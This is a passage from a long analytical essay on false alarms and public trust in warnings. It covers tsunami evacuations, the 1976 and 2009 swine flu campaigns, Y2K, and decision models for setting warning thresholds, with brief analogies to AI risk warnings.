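*Decision-Making of Evacuation from Tohoku Tsunami in 2011* (Kanai and Katada, 2012) reports that about 60% of the people who had evacuated in February 2010 did not evacuate in March 2011, partly because they remembered that the 2010 waves had been smaller than forecast. But the survey covered a large part of the Pacific coast, and official evacuation orders influenced people more than anything else, so some of the 60% may have stayed because nobody told them to leave. Knowing whether evacuation fell overall would also require counting the people who stayed in 2010 but evacuated in 2011.

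These surveys could include only survivors. For the Japanese Cabinet Office's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する集落ヒアリング調査* (2012), interviewers asked villagers what their dead neighbours had done. Villagers said that the 1960 tsunami and the first height forecast had falsely reassured some of those who died.

Some experts are more certain. In *東日本大震災と今後の津波避難対策*, an essay on lessons from the disaster, Kawata writes that the 2010 overestimate undoubtedly led officials and residents to assume that a major warning would again be followed by only a modest wave. That is plausible, and the Kuril surveys give it some support. But Kawata offered this explanation after the disaster, and nobody has measured how many people would have left in 2011 if the 2010 forecast had been accurate.

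### How a disaster changes tolerance for false alarms

In the experiment on extreme seasons, missed events made people pay more for protection, and a real disaster can have a similar effect. The 1983 tsunami killed two people on the Japanese island of Okushiri. When a much worse one struck in 1993, 78% of surveyed survivors from one district had left before the waves arrived, though only 18% had heard the instruction to leave over the loudspeakers. Half of those who gave a reason for leaving said that 1983 had made them expect a tsunami. But the memory of 1983 misled 7% into thinking they had more time. That share may have been higher among the nearly 200 people on the island who died or went missing.

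The lesson people take from a disaster depends on what it did to their own neighbourhood. The residents of Keaukaha, near Hilo, had seen the destruction of 1946 and left immediately in 1960 (Dudley, 2022). People stayed in Waiakea, which the 1946 tsunami had barely damaged, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) says this contributed to many of the deaths.

A disaster can also make people less wary of smaller waves. In an online survey in March 2010, 70.8% of Japanese respondents said that a tsunami of less than three metres would be dangerous. In April 2011, after weeks of news about far higher waves, only 45.7% said so, Live Science reported. Yet a two-metre tsunami can destroy a house. People who judge danger by the largest waves might accept many false alarms about a ten-metre tsunami and still ignore an accurate forecast of two metres.

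Yoshii shows why tolerating false alarms makes sense even for people who have not seen a disaster. Long shaking, or an earthquake strong enough for a tsunami warning, comes at most once every five or ten years in a given place. Residents who walk uphill each time will do so 10 to 20 times for each once-a-century tsunami. He estimates that each needless trip takes about ten minutes, so residents would give up two or three hours over a hundred years to survive. Hawaii's evacuations for distant earthquakes last longer and cost much more, so the argument is weaker there.

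Warning agencies respond to disasters too. The United States set up its tsunami warning centre three years after the 1946 disaster, and Pacific countries began a shared system five years after the disaster in Chile. After 2011, Japan turned to offshore sensors that could correct a first estimate based on the earthquake. Agencies also fear missed events because they may be blamed for them. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation at the La Soufrière volcano, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn before deadly eruptions elsewhere.

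A disaster does not always lead to more warnings. Its effect depends on which error people blame for the deaths. After the Joplin tornado, critics blamed years of false alarms, and American forecasters appear to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Japanese critics blamed the deaths in March 2011 on a tsunami forecast that had been too low.

### Kamchatka, July 2025

On 29 July 2025 an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula produced the first Pacific-wide tsunami since 2011. As in 2011, scientists underestimated the earthquake at first, and they later raised their estimate of its magnitude from 8.0 to 8.8. According to McCreery and colleagues, alerts led to local evacuations in countries around the Pacific, including Russia, Japan, the United States, Ecuador and Chile. The highest wave on any coastal gauge was 1.74 metres, at Kahului in Hawaii. Honolulu's roads jammed after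 the sirens sounded and employers let workers leave, as they had in 1986, but this time the roads were clear by the time the waves arrived.

In Hawaii, people argued about whether the response had been excessive. Wiens (2025), in *Don't Be Complacent, These Alerts Aren't False Alarms*, wrote that such alerts concern a real danger and deserve gratitude. The next month, an article in Civil Beat (2025) pointed out that forecasters had correctly predicted very modest waves, while sirens sounded every hour across all of Oahu. Both pieces were about how residents ought to see the evacuation. A survey after the next warning could help answer the separate question of whether it made them more or less willing to leave again.

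The dispute also shows that better science can only do so much to prevent false alarms. The 1986 evacuation was needless because nobody could predict the wave. In 2025 the forecast was good, but officials still cleared zones drawn up for larger tsunamis. Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025) reports that officials are considering how to shrink the zones to fit each forecast. They worry that people who now only need to find their house on a map would have to follow boundaries that change during the emergency. In 1960, people in Hilo stayed at home waiting for a second siren because officials had recently changed a rule that was simpler than these shifting boundaries would be.

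## Public-health alarms, prevention and suspected motives

Health warnings can be hard to judge afterwards because the response may prevent the harm. If a population is vaccinated and no epidemic comes, people may disagree about whether the vaccine worked or the alarm was false. Tsunami warnings are easier to check, because evacuating a coast has no effect on the wave and people can find out afterwards how high it was. Health warnings also differ from most weather warnings in that companies profit from the recommended protection, so the public may suspect those companies, and the experts they pay, of wanting an alarm. Both problems arose in the influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009.

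### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, respiratory disease spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Much of it was that winter's ordinary influenza, but laboratories also found a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006), investigators identified 13 soldiers with serious illness from the new virus, one of whom died, and blood tests suggested about 230 infections among the trainees. The nine patients they interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person. But the investigators never found it outside the base, and it seems to have disappeared from Fort Dix in February.

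The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of the decision, as David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters, which would have delayed production by months. One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait, but the committee recommended vaccinating people. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is a cost–loss argument that even a small chance of a pandemic justifies acting when protection is cheap and the possible loss is enormous.

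President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone, with a budget of $137 million. The manufacturers then refused to release it unless the government covered claims for side effects. Sencer and Millar believe this led people to think something was wrong with the vaccine. The programme still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. No pandemic came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. That risk would have been small compared with a deadly pandemic, but it was hard to justify when nobody was catching swine flu. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

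Four days later an opinion article in the New York Times called the programme a fiasco and blamed "the self interest of government health bureaucracy". Officials therefore faced accusations of bad motives as well as bad judgement. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer and commissioned a study of what had gone wrong.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized specialists for putting too much confidence in theories built on thin evidence, and officials for deciding more in March than they needed to. Officials could have ordered the vaccine then and decided later whether to use it, but they committed themselves to doing both. They also never settled what evidence, such as a summer without a new case, would make them reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials had paid too little attention to the long-term credibility of their institutions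 as well. They did not fault the government for taking a possible pandemic seriously.

### Did Americans become less willing to be vaccinated?

*Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Harvey Fineberg, says that public health credibility suffered. That is the usual verdict, but it does not rest on any measurement of how many people refused a later vaccine because of 1976. It is easier to document that people kept telling the story. When another swine flu virus appeared in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described the "overwrought" reaction of 1976 and raised the question of whether officials would repeat their mistakes. An article like that is evidence that journalists remembered the episode, but not that it led anyone to refuse a later vaccine.

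The limited evidence on behaviour gives little support for a strong, lasting effect. Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues (2012), in *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries*, surveyed 500 people in each country during the 2009 pandemic. In the United States 41% of adults said they had taken the pandemic vaccine, compared with 11–13% in France, Germany, Mexico and China. US government estimates were lower, at about a quarter of the population, but still well above the German figure. If 1976 had made a generation of Americans distrust swine flu vaccines, they should have been the most reluctant. A smaller effect remains possible, because Americans were also more likely than the others to take the ordinary flu vaccine.

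Even a clear fall in vaccination after 1976 would not have proved a false alarm effect, because the vaccine had injured people. Someone might have believed a later warning and still refused the next vaccine for fear of injury.

### The pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009, after a new H1N1 influenza virus had spread from Mexico and the United States to other continents. The pandemic killed far fewer people than planners had feared. By May 2010 the official count had reached 18,036 deaths, according to *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*, a Dutch study. Later estimates, which include people who died without a laboratory test, range from 150,000 to more than half a million, according to DW.

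Whether this was a false alarm depends on what WHO had warned of. A new virus did spread around the world, as the declaration said. But for years WHO had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and it removed that phrase only in early May 2009. People who still understood "pandemic" that way could reasonably say the predicted event had not happened.

Many people in Britain thought the danger of swine flu was exaggerated long before they could know the outcome. Rubin, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?*, combined 39 telephone surveys covering 42,420 people in total. Overall, 55.1% agreed that there was "too much fuss" about swine flu. The share varied between 47% and 71%, and the view was already common in the first weeks of May 2009, before anyone in Britain had died. The mild outcome cannot have caused those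 early doubts, though previous health scares might have. Researchers who surveyed people only after the pandemic could easily have mistaken this scepticism for a reaction to a false alarm.

### The charge that WHO's advisers stood to gain

Several governments had agreed vaccine contracts that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal to manufacturers. In June 2010, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation in the medical journal BMJ, reported that the man who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs had been receiving fees from Roche for lectures and consultancy. Roche makes Tamiflu, one of the drugs that governments stockpiled. The man said he had filled in a declaration of interests, but WHO published none with the guidance. WHO also kept secret the names of most of the 16 members of the Emergency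 Committee that advised it on declaring the pandemic.

The investigation established that advisers had financial ties and that WHO had not been open about them, but not that the ties had changed any decision. Flynn's (2010) report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, went further, criticising health authorities across Europe as well as WHO. In the assembly, 60 of 62 votes backed a resolution calling for more transparency, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). In its statement on the vote, PACE (2010) said that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic and that public authorities had wasted large sums.

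WHO replied that it had safeguards against conflicts of interest and had kept the names secret to protect the committee from outside influence. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, objected to the accusation that it had declared "a fake pandemic". In a letter to the BMJ, she pointed to the journal's own editorial, which said the mildness of the pandemic had almost certainly contributed to the scrutiny. The timing supports this, since some of the advisers had declared their industry ties in medical journals years earlier, but the ties became an international scandal only after the pandemic proved mild. An apparent false alarm can lead people to look for a motive they would have ignored after a disaster.

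WHO also commissioned an outside review, chaired by Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976. The review found that WHO had done well in many ways but had some shortcomings, and it found "no evidence of malfeasance", according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. Cohen and Carter had already questioned the committee's independence, because 13 of its 29 members came from WHO's own roster of experts and one of those 13 chaired the Emergency Committee. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) records that that member resigned before the review was finished. In the preface, Fineberg wrote "We were lucky this time" and treated 2009 as a near miss that showed how vulnerable the world was.

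### Flu vaccination after 2009

Ordinary flu vaccination gives a rough measure of whether people became less responsive, because health services recommend it to the same groups every year. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used pharmacy records from a sample of about 805,000 people. *Barriers to pandemic influenza vaccination and uptake of seasonal influenza vaccine* (Böhmer, Walter and colleagues, 2012) used telephone surveys in Germany. The table compares 2008/09, the last season before the pandemic, with 2010/11, the first after it. The changes are calculated from the published figures.

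| Country and group | Relative change in seasonal flu vaccination |
|---|---|
| France, aged 65 and over | −8% |
| France, under 65 with diabetes | −14% |
| France, under 65 with respiratory disease | −18% |
| Germany, aged 60 and over | −4% |
| Germany, chronically ill | −5% |
| Germany, health care workers | −15% |

Verger and colleagues themselves report larger falls, of 12–25% in most groups, but they measure them from the pandemic season, when vaccination had briefly risen. The German changes could be chance, since they are small and the 2010/11 survey covered only about 2,500 people. The French fall is much more certain, and vaccination among older people there kept falling by about 2% a season, to 48% in 2015/16.

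Verger and colleagues attribute the fall to a long crisis of confidence that began with the pandemic vaccination campaign. That is plausible, but every part of France experienced the campaign, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Flu vaccination also declined in the Netherlands and Spain, where other possible causes include milder flu seasons and disputes about how well the vaccine worked. Distrust was not the only obstacle in France. When the health insurer began sending vouchers for free vaccine to people with coronary heart disease or liver disease, vaccination in those groups rose by about 40%.

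It is also unclear how much of the resistance to the pandemic vaccine came from doubts about the warning. Only 8.8% of German adults took it. Of those who did not, 37% told Böhmer and colleagues that they feared side effects, and 34% said the vaccine was unnecessary. Only the second answer implies that they thought the danger was overstated.

### Narcolepsy and the COVID-19 vaccine

In Sweden, the fear of side effects proved justified. About 60% of the population took the pandemic vaccine Pandemrix, which caused narcolepsy, a lifelong sleep disorder, in some people, mostly children and young adults. The Swedish Medical Products Agency estimates that there were 150–200 extra cases. *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects* reports a higher figure, about 440 cases that the state has accepted as caused by the vaccine, and an official estimate that mass vaccination saved about 60 lives.

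In *Adverse Health Events and Vaccine Hesitancy*, Miltner and Riberth used national records to follow these people into the COVID-19 pandemic, more than ten years later. They compared the group with people who had taken Pandemrix without developing narcolepsy, and with people whose narcolepsy began before the campaign. Those whom the vaccine had probably harmed were 40 percentage points less likely to take a COVID-19 vaccine, and their close relatives were 10 points less likely.

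This is strong evidence that a public-health campaign can affect behaviour a decade later, but it measures the effect of an injury. Most Swedes had only read about the narcolepsy cases, and their reaction is harder to measure because nearly everyone had heard the story. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a November 2020 poll in which 26% of Swedes did not plan to take a COVID-19 vaccine and 28% were undecided. Of those opposed, 87% cited unknown side effects. But people in countries without Pandemrix had the same worry about a new vaccine, and more than four in five Swedish adults eventually had at least one dose.

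The loss of trust also seems to have been mostly limited to similar products. Miltner and Riberth found that a serious reaction to any vaccine lowered later COVID-19 vaccination by 7.5 points, while a reaction to another kind of drug lowered it by only 0.6. *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views*, based on interviews with parents in Sydney after Australia suspended a children's flu vaccine in 2010, found that any loss of trust appeared to be limited to flu vaccine, and that the suspension did not affect most of the parents' confidence in other vaccines. If false alarms work the same way, a failed flu warning should reduce trust in the next flu warning more than in a measles warning, but none of these studies tested that.

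### When precaution works

A warning about an epidemic is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. Once people act, they can observe only what happens with the precaution in place. If little harm follows, either the precaution prevented it or the danger was never serious, and the outcome looks the same in both cases. People often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists first used that name for the different idea that most cases of a disease can occur among the many people at low risk.

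In the flood example, a resident who gave even odds to a claimed 90% chance of flooding should have lowered her belief in the claim to 9% after one false alarm. Prevention makes the change much smaller. Suppose health officials say there is a 90% chance of an epidemic without vaccination, and that a vaccination campaign would prevent 95% of such epidemics. If they are right and the campaign goes ahead, the chance of an epidemic is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, so a quiet winter is 95.5% likely. If the danger is imaginary, a quiet winter is certain. Someone who began with even odds should therefore lower their belief only from 50% to about 49% after a quiet winter. The quiet winter doesn't prove that the alarm was false, as a critic might claim, or that the campaign worked, as a minister might.

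To tell a false alarm from successful prevention, people need to know what happened in similar places that took no precautions. In 1976 roughly four out of five Americans went unvaccinated and did not catch swine flu. The virus had also vanished months before the first injection, so the vaccine cannot explain its absence. The comparison for 2009 is less clear but supports a similar conclusion. Much of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked, and Germany, where few people took it, also had a fairly mild pandemic. Vaccination saved some lives in 2009, but it was not the main reason the pandemic killed fewer people than planners had feared.

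### The year 2000 computer problem

Many of the computer breakdowns predicted for 1 January 2000 did not happen, but these warnings are harder to judge because people had made enormous efforts to prevent the breakdowns. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers and governments warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. When the date passed with few serious failures, many programmers said the repairs had worked. Sceptics said the danger had been exaggerated, and some blamed the consultants who had been paid to make the repairs.

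Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less, and they did not suffer widespread breakdowns either. Many small firms and schools in the United States had also done little, and they had few problems. If expensive repairs had been the only thing preventing disaster, these places should have fared much worse, so the comparison is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. It also suggests that many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

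But it does not show that the problem was imaginary or that the United States could safely have done nothing. A country whose power stations relied less on computers had less to lose, so the few problems it had in January are weak evidence of what an unprepared United States would have faced. Countries that spent little also benefited from other people's work, because software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, much as unvaccinated people benefit when their neighbours are vaccinated. A country could also repair its banks and nuclear plants, ignore everything else, and still appear to have done almost nothing.

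Some errors got through. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A count of national breakdowns misses such errors, which don't stop a country's electricity supply and can go unnoticed for months. A better study would compare organisations that repaired a piece of software with others that used it unrepaired, and record every error in both groups.

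### Wrong or dishonest?

People who conclude that an alarm was false may think the warner made a mistake or had something to gain. Some respondents to the tornado survey called false alarms lies, and critics accuse AI companies of profiting from alarm. In *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012) described these as distrust of competence and distrust of motives, and found signs of both after the 2009 pandemic. They surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust in seven of the eight institutions they asked about fell, with the largest drops for WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations.

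In the second survey, 72% thought the vaccine could have unknown or problematic side effects, which is mainly a doubt about competence. Of those asked about the government's role, 44% distrusted its motives, believing it had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that trust in WHO and in the drug companies fell together because of the conflict-of-interest allegations reported shortly before the second survey. But the survey had no comparison group that had missed the news, and trust in medical organisations also fell.

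The two kinds of distrust have different effects on how much people can learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger. If an honest warner issues warnings in 80% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. A less competent but honest warner would raise it by less. If the warner profits from alarm and would issue the warning regardless of the danger, the estimate should stay at 10%. Suspicion of motives also determines which way people expect the warning to be wrong. In the British forecasting experiment, people who distrusted forecasts that had missed extreme seasons paid more for protection. Someone who suspects a warner of profiting from fear will expect exaggeration and is likely to pay less.

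Laboratory experiments suggest that trust is harder to restore after deception than after selfish behaviour alone. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had participants repeatedly decide whether to give money to a partner who could share the proceeds or keep them. Trust recovered when a selfish partner became reliable, but if the partner had also deceived them, it never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of reliable behaviour.

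The best response also depends on the accusation. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate wrongdoing, presumably because an apology confirmed that the accountant was dishonest. A denial did less good when evidence of guilt emerged later.

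These experiments involved strangers and small stakes, and the deceived participants knew that their partner had lied. After 2009 the public had only allegations, and an official review eventually found no malfeasance. The second Swiss survey ended in June 2010, almost a year before the review appeared, so it cannot show whether the finding restored trust in WHO.

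## Choosing when and how to warn listeners who may discount the warning

A forecaster who expects people to discount the next warning can wait for stronger evidence before issuing it, so that fewer warnings turn out false. Whether this helps depends on how often a warning can be wrong and still be worth issuing.

### How many false alarms are worthwhile?

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) work out when the shepherd boy in the fable should warn the village. Suppose he thinks a wolf is near with probability p. If he stays silent, the village's expected loss is pL, where L is the value of the sheep a wolf would kill. If he warns and everyone comes running, the village pays C, the cost of the interrupted work, whether or not there is a wolf. He should therefore warn whenever pL is greater than C, or p > C/L. Roulston and Smith assume that six villagers each lose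 an hour's work worth $10, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost–loss ratio is then $60 ÷ $600, or 0.1, so the boy should warn whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

If each warning from the boy who cried wolf had just over a 10% chance of being right, nearly 90% of his warnings would be false, and the village would still gain by responding to all of them. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms, but an honest boy whose warnings each had a 10% chance of being right would start with three false alarms 73% of the time.

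Real warnings reach people with very different cost–loss ratios. Leaving home costs more for someone who would lose a day's pay, and staying is more dangerous for someone in a mobile home, so no single warning threshold suits everyone. Uppsala University's *Researchers want to change the way we warn about natural disasters* (2026) reports that researchers want warnings personalised to each recipient's location, mobility and family. Forecasters could also state the probability and let people apply their own ratios, if people can do so sensibly.

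### Raising the threshold for sceptical listeners

The cost–loss rule assumes that everyone complies, but Roulston and Smith let compliance depend on the warning threshold, p_w. The share of people who comply is q = p_w^λ, where λ measures how intolerant they are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone complies whatever the threshold. If λ is 1, 10% of people comply at a 10% threshold and 60% at a 60% threshold. If λ is 3, only 22% comply even at a 60% threshold.

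In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. The average cost, as a fraction of L, is then

J = 1/2 − q[(1 − p_w²)/2 − c(1 − p_w)],

where c is the cost–loss ratio. The 1/2 is what the village would lose if nobody ever warned it. Inside the brackets is the loss that warnings could prevent, minus the cost of responding to them, and the village gets only the share q of that saving. The table gives the results for c = 0.1.

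| Policy | Threshold | FAR | Compliance | Average cost (share of L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | none | none | none | 0.50 |
| Cost–loss rule, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 45% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Best threshold, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 21% | 59% | 0.33 |
| Cost–loss rule, everyone complies | 0.10 | 45% | 100% | 0.095 |

If listeners dislike false alarms this much, the boy should warn them only when he is at least 59% sure. That cuts the average cost by 28%, but full compliance at the original threshold would cut it by 79%. Even mild intolerance can justify a higher threshold when protection costs very little compared with the loss it prevents. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01 and λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half.

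These cases assume that a wolf comes half the time. Because disasters and confident forecasts of them are rare, Roulston and Smith also model forecasts that become steadily less common as the stated probability rises. Suppose a hazard occurs on 10% of occasions, only one forecast in 55 exceeds 40%, the cost–loss ratio is 0.1 and λ is 3. By their formula, warning at 10% would reduce the average cost by 37% if everyone complied, but by only 0.04% with intolerant listeners. For those listeners, the best threshold is about 40%, which reduces the average cost by about 0.5%.

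Roulston and Smith find the same pattern more generally. When confident forecasts are rare and listeners are intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because the listeners respond only to near-certainty, which the forecaster can hardly ever offer. This weakens one possible defence of the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. Imperfect compliance could make such a high threshold the best one for rare storms, but only if people were so intolerant that the choice of threshold made little difference.

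The equation for compliance is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say the true relationship is poorly understood. People also copy their neighbours, so compliance might rise or fall suddenly instead of following a smooth curve. A more serious problem is that, in the model, missed events don't reduce trust. If missed events also make people less likely to comply, as they may have done in the road-salting experiment, the model exaggerates the benefit of warning less often.

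### When the warner has a reason to over-warn

Roulston and Smith treat intolerance of false alarms as a fixed trait of the listeners. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, show that low compliance can also come from the warner's incentives. Their model is a game between an authority and a single evacuee in a building. The authority sees a signal of whether there is a threat, for example from a smoke detector, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee knows how reliable the signal is but cannot see it. If she receives an order, she works out how likely a threat is, given how readily the authority issues orders, and decides whether to leave. The game is in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

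The evacuee and the authority come into conflict if a needless evacuation costs her much more than it costs the authority. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance of a threat each day, and the signal is right 80% of the time. Staying during a threat causes a loss of $1.5 million, which both want to avoid, and leaving removes 99% of that risk. Leaving costs the evacuee $1,000. Her absence costs the authority $100, and giving the order costs it $20 more.

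After a reassuring signal, a small chance of a threat remains, and evacuating would prevent an expected loss of about $186. Evacuation costs the authority $120 and the evacuee $1,000, so the authority wants her to leave but she would rather stay. After an alarming signal, the expected loss is almost $3,000, so both want her to leave.

If she obeyed every order, the authority would order an evacuation every day. She would then learn nothing from an order and would do better to stay, because leaving on an average day prevents an expected loss of only about $740. If she obeyed none, the authority would stop paying to give orders. In equilibrium, the authority orders an evacuation after every alarming signal and about 60% of reassuring ones, and she obeys about 23% of its orders.

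These results use the formulas and most of the figures of Rigos and colleagues, but change the evacuee's cost of leaving, which they set at $200. At that cost, she would gain by leaving even on an average day, so she would obey every order, and the partial compliance they report for their example could not occur.

A more accurate signal restores full compliance. If it is right more than about 86% of the time, the danger after a reassuring signal is too small for the authority to order an evacuation. The authority then orders one only after an alarming signal, so the evacuee leaves, provided she knows that the signal has improved. For AI, outside testers who confirm a developer's findings could give listeners that knowledge.

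Making orders more expensive has the same effect. After a reassuring signal, the authority gains about $86 ($186 − $100) from an evacuation, before the cost of the order. If an order costs more than that, the authority will give one only after an alarming signal, so the evacuee can trust it. An AI developer bears a similar cost when it accompanies a warning with a delayed release and loses sales of the model.

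Rigos and colleagues prefer better detection to a more expensive order, because the extra money is wasted even when the threat is real. A penalty for exaggeration would avoid that waste, since an honest warner would not incur it. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) analysed such a penalty for a forecaster who states probabilities. They found that the listener responds less to the forecasts when the penalty is small.

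The evacuee in this game remembers no false alarms. She doubts orders because she understands the authority's interests, and she would doubt even the first one. If a real audience reasons like her, a warner cannot win it over just by explaining past false alarms. The warner would have to show better evidence or accept some loss for warning.

### A probability or an instruction?

Forecasters can also reword a warning without changing when they issue it. The table, based on figures from LeClerc's dissertation, compares the effects of stating the chance of freezing with those of raising the threshold in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment. The best possible policy would have cost $920 a night.

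| Advice to students | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% threshold, no probability | 1.11 | 2.42 | $1,050 |
| 30% threshold, no probability | 1.10 | 2.69 | $1,033 |
| 20% threshold, with probability | 1.20 | 2.83 | $991 |

Stating the probability was the only change that made a significant difference. It increased compliance and removed almost half of the avoidable cost, though the rise in trust could have been due to chance. It did not help when the aid warned far too readily. With a 10% threshold, compliance was 1.05 without the probability and 1.06 with it. Salt was worth its price only when the chance of freezing was above 20%, so students who saw a 12% chance had good reason to ignore advice to buy it.

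A plain recommendation works better than a probability when a forecast calls for the action that is usually best, but worse when it calls for the exceptional action. In Bolton and Katok's game, when the forecast called for the usual action, students chose correctly 86–87% of the time if they saw only a recommendation and 78–81% if they saw only a probability. When it called for the exceptional action, they chose correctly 62–68% of the time with only a recommendation and 88–94% with only a probability. Students who saw both did about as well in each case as those who saw only the better format.

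False alarms help explain the difference. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that students took the exceptional action when it was right, by about 9% among those who saw only recommendations and about 5% among those who saw probabilities. A student who stops believing the forecasts goes back to the usual action, so lost trust does little harm when the usual action is right. However, Bolton and Katok's count of wrong forecasts mixes false alarms with missed events, because it includes losses that the forecast had advised students to risk.

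These results seem to favour giving probabilities, since most warnings ask people to do something exceptional, but a second experiment by LeClerc suggests otherwise for rare disasters. Students again managed winter roads, but on one night the temperature might fall to 0°F or below. A special salt treatment cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so it was worth buying if the chance of extreme cold was above about 17%. Some students saw only a temperature forecast. Others also saw either the probability of extreme cold or how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought the treatment.

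| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature forecast only | With probability | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Each figure comes from only about 24 students, but the differences are very large. When the chance was 31%, almost twice the level at which the treatment was worth buying, fewer than a third of the students who saw the probability bought it. Those who saw only a forecast of 2°F were much more likely to buy it.

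The two sets of results are compatible. When protection was expensive in Bolton and Katok's game, it was worth buying only if the chance of a loss was above 75%, and a number that high is alarming in itself. LeClerc's students needed to act on chances of 24% or 31%, which many people may take to mean the event probably won't happen. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings* found a similar split.

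A 2024 article compared tornado warnings that showed only the outline of the warned area with warnings that also showed probabilities. When the outline covered every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities trusted the warnings more and made more correct decisions about shelter where the chance was high, but fewer where it was low.

A forecaster who honestly reports the low probability of a catastrophe may therefore persuade people to do nothing, even when the possible loss is large enough to justify acting. Relative odds prompt more people to act, but 41% of LeClerc's students who saw them bought the treatment when it was not worth the money. Relative odds can also mislead, because a danger ten times greater than usual may still be tiny.

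Giving advice together with the probability looks more promising. In an earlier road-salting experiment, LeClerc found that advice alone was mostly ineffective, though it did prompt students to act when the chance of freezing was low. Students who received both advice and probabilities made the best decisions. Some leaders of AI companies have publicly stated a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but listeners can't learn from a number alone what to do about it.

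### Graded alerts

A warning scale with several levels lets officials report a modest danger without using their most alarming signal. The US National Weather Service has two levels for tornadoes, the watch and the more urgent warning. In principle, people with a lot to lose could act at the lower level while others waited for the higher one.

Whether this works depends on what people think each level means. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022) with 489 students, most of them from a state where tornadoes are rare. Each student saw seven forecasts for each of 40 simulated storms and could spend points on shelter to avoid a larger loss. Some students saw the words "watch" and "warning", some saw colours, some saw percentages, and some saw colours with percentages.

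When the true chance of a tornado was 25–40%, the highest range, every group overestimated it. The average overestimate was 42 percentage points for students who saw colours, 34 for those who saw watches and warnings, and 18 for those who saw a single percentage. Students who saw colours were also the most likely to confuse a tornado's likelihood with its severity, although the instructions said that all the storms were equally severe.

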